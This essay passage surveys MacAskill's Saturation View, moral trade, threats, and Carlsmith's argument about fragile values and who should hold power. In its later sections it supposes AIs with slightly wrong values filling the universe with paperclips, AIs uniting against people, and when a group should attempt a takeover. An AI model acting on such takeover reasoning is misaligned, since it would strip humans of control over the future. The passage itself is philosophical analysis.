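MacAskill's other answer compares the universe to a single life. Someone who chooses a varied life over her best moment repeated makes some of her future moments worse than they could have been, but she can justify this by saying that her life as a whole is richer. MacAskill suggests that the boundaries between people may not matter much morally. If so, the richness of the universe as a whole could justify giving Thornley's complainant less. But the person who chooses a varied life is compensated by living the rest of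 it, while Thornley's complainant gets nothing from the lives of strangers. MacAskill's answer therefore works only for those who already think of everyone as, in some sense, one person.

Valuing variety in this way can leave individuals much worse off. In the model with separate types, suppose a familiar kind of bliss already has 1,000 units. Adding another 999,000 units increases the world's value by about 0.001, while the first 0.002 units of a new kind of pleasure add about 0.002. As one critic put it, giving one person the first M&M anyone has ever eaten could matter more than giving perfect bliss to any number of people, if that kind of bliss were already common enough. MacAskill can reply that this happens only with astronomical numbers of near-copies, where our intuitions may be unreliable. But the Repugnant Conclusion also involves astronomical numbers, and another reader objected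 that if it counts against the total view, cases like this should count against MacAskill's view.

A reader whose identical twin lives an eerily similar life asked whether he has less moral worth than other people. On MacAskill's preferred version of the view, two similar lives are worth almost exactly twice as much as one, so ordinary duplicates like these are little cause for worry.

A critic named Vitalik worried that the theory could favor inequality. If a billion people live equally good, ordinary lives, it might imply that any extra resources should go to one person, so that the world gains a tycoon. MacAskill replies that wellbeing isn't part of an experience's type, so making someone better off adds no variety unless the person's life also changes in kind. If variety stays the same, inequality is never an improvement. He accepts that an unequal world could be better if it were more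 varied, just as someone who values art might prefer an unequal world with great art to an equal one without it. The reply is only partly reassuring, because great wealth usually changes what a life is like.

The same problem can arise without any tycoons. If the theory applied to whole lives, it could recommend helping someone unusual over someone ordinary who was worse off and would benefit more. This is a major reason MacAskill prefers to apply it to experiences, since an ordinary person and an unusual one may have the same headache.

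### Suffering, and a universe that is already full

It's much less clear that variety matters for bad experiences. MacAskill compares a Diverse Hell, in which everyone suffers a different torture, with a Uniform Hell, in which everyone is a copy of the person who suffers most in the Diverse Hell. He has a weak intuition that the Diverse Hell is worse. One reader who considered the comparison found that he just wanted less suffering, and took this as a reason to distrust the intuition about good lives too.

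If MacAskill's formula treats suffering in the same way as happiness, more suffering of a familiar kind makes the world hardly any worse. In the model with a million types, a hell of any size that used only one kind of torture would cancel at most a millionth of the greatest possible value. It could even be better to add an enormous amount of suffering together with one barely good life than to do nothing. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers it the strongest objection to his theory.

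He could put all suffering into a single type whose effects cover the whole wheel. Variety would then make no difference to how bad a hell was, but extra suffering would still count for less and less. Or he could put no limit on how bad suffering can be. The value of good things would still have a limit, so a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certain paradise.

MacAskill argues that a similar problem affects every theory that limits how bad things can be and tells people to maximise expected value. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or you can choose an option that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering would be great enough, any such theory favours the second option. The Saturation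 View shares this conclusion with other theories, but that doesn't make it easier to accept.

If aliens have already had a certain experience often enough, having it again on Earth also adds very little value. MacAskill thinks this would rarely matter, because alien lives would have to be very similar to ours to make a difference. He also finds it natural that we should create something new if trillions of perfect replicas of ancient Egypt have already existed. Critics reply that a person's joy or agony is no less real because of events in a galaxy she will never hear about. We also can't find out what those events are.

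An infinite universe makes this much worse. If chance produces every possible experience infinitely many times, as in Bostrom's argument against Unification, every point on the wheel is already as bright as it can get, and nothing we do could make the world better or worse. MacAskill considers accepting this, but leans towards measuring value with hyperreal numbers. These include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Each good experience would then add an infinitesimal amount of value, which is enough to rank our options. Someone who thinks there is some real chance that the universe doesn't already contain every experience could also let that possibility guide her, since her choices would then make a finite difference. But the theory would still imply that, in a universe that does contain them all infinitely many times, torturing someone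 is only infinitesimally bad.

### Variety as insurance

Someone who sees no value in variety itself may still want it as insurance against being wrong about what is valuable. Suppose there are ten ways to use the universe's resources, only one is worth anything, and we have no idea which. Splitting the resources evenly guarantees that a tenth of them go to the valuable use.

On a linear view, this guarantees a tenth of the best achievable value. Putting everything into one use gives a 10% chance of all that value, so the expected value is the same. If one use is even slightly more likely to be right, maximising expected value means putting everything into it. Hedging therefore gives a linear total utilitarian no reason to avoid a monoculture, unless she is also risk-averse. If Homogeneity still seems worse to her, hedging may explain her preference but can't justify it.

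On a bounded view, splitting the resources can be far better than putting everything into one use. Suppose x units put into the right use have a value of x / (1 + x), and there are 10,000 units. A tenth of them gets 99.9% of the value that all of them would get, while putting everything into one use still has a 90% chance of getting nothing. With only 1 unit, the split gets about 18% of the best achievable value. Like the Saturation View, this argument for variety is strongest when the future is large. But insurance requires only as many kinds of life as there are serious candidates for what is valuable, perhaps a dozen, while MacAskill's theory may require trillions of trillions.

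Variety can also serve as insurance only temporarily. If people could find out which of the ten uses was right by using 1% of their resources to try them all, they could put the other 99% into the right one. Variety would last only until they found it, and a monoculture would follow.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that the exploring could never be over. It draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought societies learn which lives are worth living through "experiments in living", and on Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought people need a variety of situations to develop their abilities. On this account, people work out what is worth caring about as they live, so no theorist can map valuable experiences in advance. This is a serious objection to treating any particular version of MacAskill's wheel as final. It also gives a free society a reason to keep many ways of life going,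 even if it hasn't decided whether variety matters in itself. But it doesn't settle whether Homogeneity would be worse if its inhabitants had found the best life, which is the case MacAskill asks about.

A civilisation unsure which theory is right could compare how much value it would lose by acting on the wrong one. Suppose the most efficient kind of life produces 100 units of wellbeing from given resources and the others average 90. If only total wellbeing matters, spreading resources across every kind of life loses about 10% of the achievable value. If the Saturation View is right and the civilisation is large enough, copying the most efficient life loses nearly all of it. These percentages favour variety, but the civilisation would also need to compare how much value is at stake under each theory. A linear theory, such as the total view, may put far more at stake than a bounded one, such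 as the Saturation View.

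## Whether people could reach a narrow target by aiming at it

People may hit even a narrow target if they aim well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers three ways humanity might reach a mostly-great future even if few futures are mostly great. Most people might come to agree on what is best and pursue it. A minority might pursue what is best and trade with everyone else. Or a great future might arise while people pursue other things, as wings evolved without any animal trying to fly.

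MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the future would achieve less than 1% of its possible value in expectation. He raised the figure to about 10% because of some of these arguments, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after closer study.

### If most people came to agree

Agreement helps only if people care about getting the answer right. Alice, for example, might help the poor because she cares about them, and continue even if she learned that something else would do more good. For the first route to work, most people with power would have to be willing to change what they do when they learn such things. If they were, and good reasoning led them all to the correct moral view, even a global dictator might produce a mostly-great future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought this would happen.

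MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are unlikely to reach a narrow target by aiming at it. People with very different worldviews already agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pushed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

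Past moral progress is weak evidence too. We judge history by modern values, so it seems to have moved in the right direction. Much of that progress also happened because mistreated people protested, but chickens can't protest, and digital servants wouldn't if they were content.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. People might also ignore the advice. For example, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after thousands of years of reflection, you could no longer justify it when strangers needed the money more.

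A more hopeful argument is that very rich people will run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on doing good. There is little sign of this yet. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish wants also have no limit, such as the desire for more and more shrines to oneself.

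The last argument against agreement is about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view may strike most people as alien, and they might avoid learning it or not act on it. If there are none, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same view after reflection. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kind of brain produces them most efficiently. On a linear view with a fat tail, each could lose almost everything they value because of that disagreement. It would matter much less if many kinds of experience were about equally good, so the case against agreement depends on the case for a very narrow target.

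### If nobody aims at the best

People could reach a great future without aiming at it, but only if something connects what they want with what is best. A ship's crew that cares only about its wages can still reach the right island if someone pays it to get there. In the same way, people who wanted wealth for themselves and their families made the whole world richer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one way people could reach a narrow target. If only wellbeing matters, and having a truly good experience makes people more likely to recognise it as good, then people looking for the best life for themselves would tend to find the same wonderful experiences. But the best experiences may require a mind so unlike ours that nobody could have them and remain the same person. Self-interest also gives people little reason to create additional happy lives.

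Some good things, such as knowledge, are useful for many other purposes, so people with almost any aim will produce some of them. But they will probably produce much less than people who value those things for their own sake. Someone who wants to be well read will own fewer books than someone who wants as many books as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a future nobody aimed at could be very good in absolute terms but would probably not be mostly great.

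### Trading with people who want something else

They are more hopeful about a minority that finds the right view and trades with others. A rich collector can buy most of the Roman coins bearing Julius Caesar's portrait with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Moral trade works similarly, except that at least one side trades to make the world better by its own standards.

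Suppose 99% of people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and have no use for other galaxies. The remaining 1% are total utilitarians, who want as many galaxies as possible. If everyone starts with an equal share of everything, the utilitarians own 1% of the Milky Way and 200 million of the 20 billion other galaxies. They trade their part of the Milky Way for the majority's share of the other galaxies. The majority then goes from 99% of what it wants to 100%, and the utilitarians go from 1% to almost 100%.

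Now suppose two groups both want all the resources they can get. One cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom, and each owns 50 units of resources. If they work separately, each gets 50 units of what it wants. Trade helps only if the same minds can serve both groups. Suppose a mind that is both blissful and wise has 55% as much bliss as the most blissful mind the same resources could support, and 55% as much wisdom as the wisest. Using all 100 units to make such minds gives each group 55 units of what it wants, only 10% more than it would get separately. If both figures were 45%, each group would get only 45 units and would do better working separately.

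A perfect compromise between two groups could at most double what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require at least a hundred groups and a kind of mind that was nearly ideal for all of them. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares mainly about nature.

So if the correct view is linear, its success depends mostly on how much its supporters own before they trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess very roughly that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people with linear preferences. Even if all those altruists agreed, they might control only about 1% of the resources that other groups with unlimited wants were also competing for.

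### Threats

Groups that can bargain can also threaten one another. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less left for what he values, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he would probably think the world would have been better without her.

A few threats can cancel the gains from trade. Suppose trade puts 100 units of resources to good use, each producing one unit of value. Suppose suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the top of MacAskill's rough range. If people use 1 of the 100 units to carry out threats, the total falls from 100 to 99 − 10 = 89. If they use 5, it falls to 45, and if they use 10, to −10, which is worse than extinction. Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. People with the right values could lose most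 of their resources by giving in, and they may be less willing to make threats themselves.

The table gives MacAskill and Moorhouse's view of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. They assume that some people find the correct moral view and that nothing else prevents trade.

| If the correct view has | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit, with bad subtracted from good first | Likely, unless bad things count for much more | Likely |
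| An upper limit, with good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit | Unlikely, unless it fits well with other views | Unlikely, unless it fits well with other views |

The second row looks too optimistic if the only change is that people prevent threats. On the view that good and bad count separately, one miserable star system can spoil an enormous civilisation, whether the misery results from a threat or from ordinary neglect. People who hold this view would have to pay others to prevent almost all suffering everywhere. A law against threats might help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. They say they haven't studied threats in much depth, and that other researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

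### Paying for variety together

The competition between bliss and wisdom assumed that the two groups shared no goals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers people who mostly want different things but share some weaker preferences. A moral public good, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, is something many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it.

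In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something that everybody values, such as a flourishing civilisation. They each value a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so acting alone, they all choose the simulations. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies of the shared good instead of one galaxy of simulations, which makes each of them a thousand times better off by their own standards. With only two people, switching would make both worse off, so the example favours spreading power widely.

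Variety might be a good of this kind. Suppose a thousand groups each own one galaxy, and each group gets 1 unit of value from filling its galaxy with its favourite kind of life. The universe will then contain at most a thousand kinds of life, all of them some group's favourite. Suppose each group also values variety, and gets 0.01 units from any galaxy filled with kinds of life that are nobody's favourite. A group that gave up a tenth of its galaxy to these other kinds would lose 0.1 and gain only 0.001. If every group did so, they would fill the equivalent of a hundred galaxies, and each group would lose 0.1 and gain 1.

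This works only for people who want variety. In *The saturation view some responses*, MacAskill accepts that some people would prefer a universe of identical best lives. Those people would have no reason to contribute.

Even groups that want variety would prefer the others to pay for it. If there are a thousand groups, a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign removes that temptation, but if each is independently 99% likely to sign, the chance that they all do is about 0.004%. If 900 signatures are enough, each group can hope the contract will succeed without it. A group might also change its own values so that it no longer cared about variety and nobody could persuade it to pay. Forethought therefore favours a government that taxes people to fund shared goods they vote for. A universe of completely independent owners would have trouble doing this, and a dictator wouldn't have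 enough trading partners to make the shared good worthwhile.

The result also depends on people spending more on shared goods when each dollar achieves more, but at present people rarely give more to charity when they learn that some charities do far more good with the same money. People might also cooperate on goals that aren't worth achieving, such as punishing wrongdoers too harshly or leaving most of space empty.

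### Human paperclippers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* why people should trust one another with the future if small differences in values are fatal. Yudkowsky's argument is about powerful AI systems with slightly wrong values, but the general argument also applies to people: similar goals lead to very different places when someone pursues them to an extreme. If this is correct, other people may be as dangerous to your values as an AI would be.

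Some of Carlsmith's friends think a universe of endlessly repeated bliss would be good, and some are content with experience machines. If they kept these views after careful reflection, Yudkowsky would have reason to see them roughly as most people see an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. Classical utilitarians might also split into groups that each want to fill the universe with a slightly different kind of pleasure. Someone who took this reasoning far enough could trust only herself, and only until an experience such as reading a book or falling in love changed her values slightly.

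Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people, if they had total control, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But anyone who agrees with him and still fears a slightly flawed AI has to explain how people differ from such an AI.

One answer is that people are similar enough to aim at the same target. They have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, and they may mostly differ in how much weight they give the same values, which does much less harm than leaving a value out. But nobody has shown how much similarity is enough. Many human values also refer to particular people. If Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves, they can have almost identical psychologies and still want to use the same resources differently. If the differences between people do turn out to be mild, an AI trained on human writing might also differ from us only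 mildly.

Another answer is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. It also combines two questions, whether reflection would bring people's values closer together and whether the remaining differences would matter. Small differences in values might lead to equally good futures or to very different ones.

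MacAskill and Moorhouse are particularly doubtful that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. If the target is very narrow, a shared human background can't lead everyone to it. Convergence would have to come from something about the world, such as better arguments for the correct view, and other kinds of minds might respond to those arguments too. They think it more likely that either almost nobody converges or many kinds of minds do.

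MacAskill and Moorhouse think that seeking as much power as possible isn't the best way to help, even though it might seem so if almost nobody converges. They compare two cases. In the first, almost nobody converges, you have a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. Increasing your power a hundredfold would add about a millionth of that value. In the second, many kinds of minds converge, and the future will achieve 10% of its possible value if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point would also add a millionth, and they think a person who devoted her life to it could do more than that. However, this comparison assumes that the same amount is at stake in both cases.

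### One ruler or many

The remaining answer to Carlsmith is that no one should have total control. Much of the danger in his examples comes from someone pursuing a single set of values across the whole universe without resistance. People have never needed identical values to live together, because laws, other people's power and ordinary incentives limit what each person can do.

But dividing power doesn't guarantee a good result for someone who has none. If a thousand AIs share the universe and none of them cares about people, they might fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins. Having more rulers helps only slightly if the target is tiny. If each AI independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of having the right values, the chance that at least one of a thousand does is about one in a million. The AIs might also bargain so thoroughly that they act like a single agent. Carlsmith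 concludes that agents with good values need enough power of their own to protect those values, though not total control.

People are in a better position if they keep some power. The rest of humanity is billions of times as powerful as one selfish man, doesn't share his goals, and could easily take everything he owns. It usually lets him keep a home and live more or less as he likes, because of laws, moral norms and some respect for him as a person. One reader of Carlsmith's essay added that ordinary population growth also adds people who don't share our exact values and reduces each person's share of power. He doubted that the average person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The analogy is weaker for AIs that don't depend on us or that unite against us, and the reader accepted that such details matter a great deal.

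Living together may also improve agents' values. Agents who need one another reward honesty and cooperation, and they are more likely to notice when someone has overlooked something important. These pressures can make a mixed society less fragile than one under a single ruler who never has to listen to anyone, but the pressures disappear if one agent becomes strong enough to ignore the rest.

Competition can also be wasteful. A commenter on a talk by Carlsmith considered "locusts", competitors that do little except spread and consume resources. The commenter estimated that there was about an 80% chance that attackers in space would find it hard to take resources from defenders, and that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

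### Leaving room for others

Values are also less fragile if whoever has power cares at least a little about what others want. When resources are abundant, someone whose wants have a limit can get nearly everything she wants from 1% of the total. If a powerful agent gives her that share, she loses little even if it has very different values and spends the other 99% on things she finds worthless, as long as she doesn't mind what happens there.

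The same gift does little for someone whose wants have no limit. Kindness can also fail because so many other things matter more to the agent, just as a person who sincerely wishes ants well may never do anything for them. And it can fail if the agent misunderstands what others want or replaces it with what the agent thinks they should want.

Institutions could achieve something similar while relying less on kindness. If two groups each expect to get nothing from a future run by the other, each has a reason to try to seize control, even if its chance of success is small. But if one group credibly guarantees the other 90% of what it wants, the second group should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%, assuming that failure would leave it with nothing. Such a guarantee could protect people from AIs, AIs from people, or people from one another, but it is worth little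 if the stronger side can later break it without consequences.

### Viatopia and the nearer hill

These arrangements don't require anyone to know what the best future looks like. Neither does viatopia, the temporary state that MacAskill wants society to reach first. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he explains that the name means "by way of this place". A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still get a good education, and lost travellers can still climb to where they can see the land around them.

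MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, peaceful cooperation and a very low risk of catastrophe. Its people would also keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments tend to win. One version is the "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity works out what the good life is. The *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* lists practical steps towards keeping options open, such as preventing autocracy after very capable AI arrives, delaying the use of resources in space, and making important agreements explicitly temporary.

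Some of these aims conflict. MacAskill wants viatopia to be hard to overturn, but he also wants to keep options open. Whoever writes the rules has to decide which options are too dangerous to keep, and that decision already depends on a view of what is good.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians describe an ideal society and try to build it, but one generation's ideals have often horrified later generations. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", in which people fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough when superintelligence arrives, because many enormous problems may arise at once and people will need a way to decide which matter most.

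In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that moving to a better society similar to our own may take us further from the best society overall, so people sometimes have to choose between a sure improvement and progress towards an ideal. He also argued that we understand societies like our own much better than very different ones, so our judgements about a distant ideal are less reliable than our judgements about the improvement.

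Suppose a society scores 30 on some scale. It can move to a nearby hill worth 50, or head the opposite way for a peak worth 100 and risk getting stuck in a valley worth 20. Heading for the peak has the higher expected value only if the chance of reaching it is above 37.5%. If the peak is worth 1,000, a chance of about 3% is enough. People with linear views can therefore justify large sacrifices for a small chance of success, although nobody has seen a society at the peak, so both its value and the chance of reaching it are guesses.

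A critic can add that MacAskill and Moorhouse are themselves fairly pessimistic about reaching the best futures. If we will probably miss, we might do better to look for good societies that are easy to reach and hard to lose. Supporters of viatopia can reply that they want people to consider the chance of a great future among other things, not to maximise it however badly the future might otherwise turn out. They hope this will usually favour the same policies as steady improvement. For example, preventing a small group from taking all the power is a good idea on either approach.

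The two approaches are more likely to conflict over how fast to develop AI. Moving faster might cure diseases sooner and make everyone richer, while moving more slowly might give people time to become wiser and better at cooperating. Someone who wants to fix the most urgent problems has a strong reason to want the cures soon. MacAskill worries that people might take such benefits in ways that make the long-term future worse, but waiting would harm people who are already ill.
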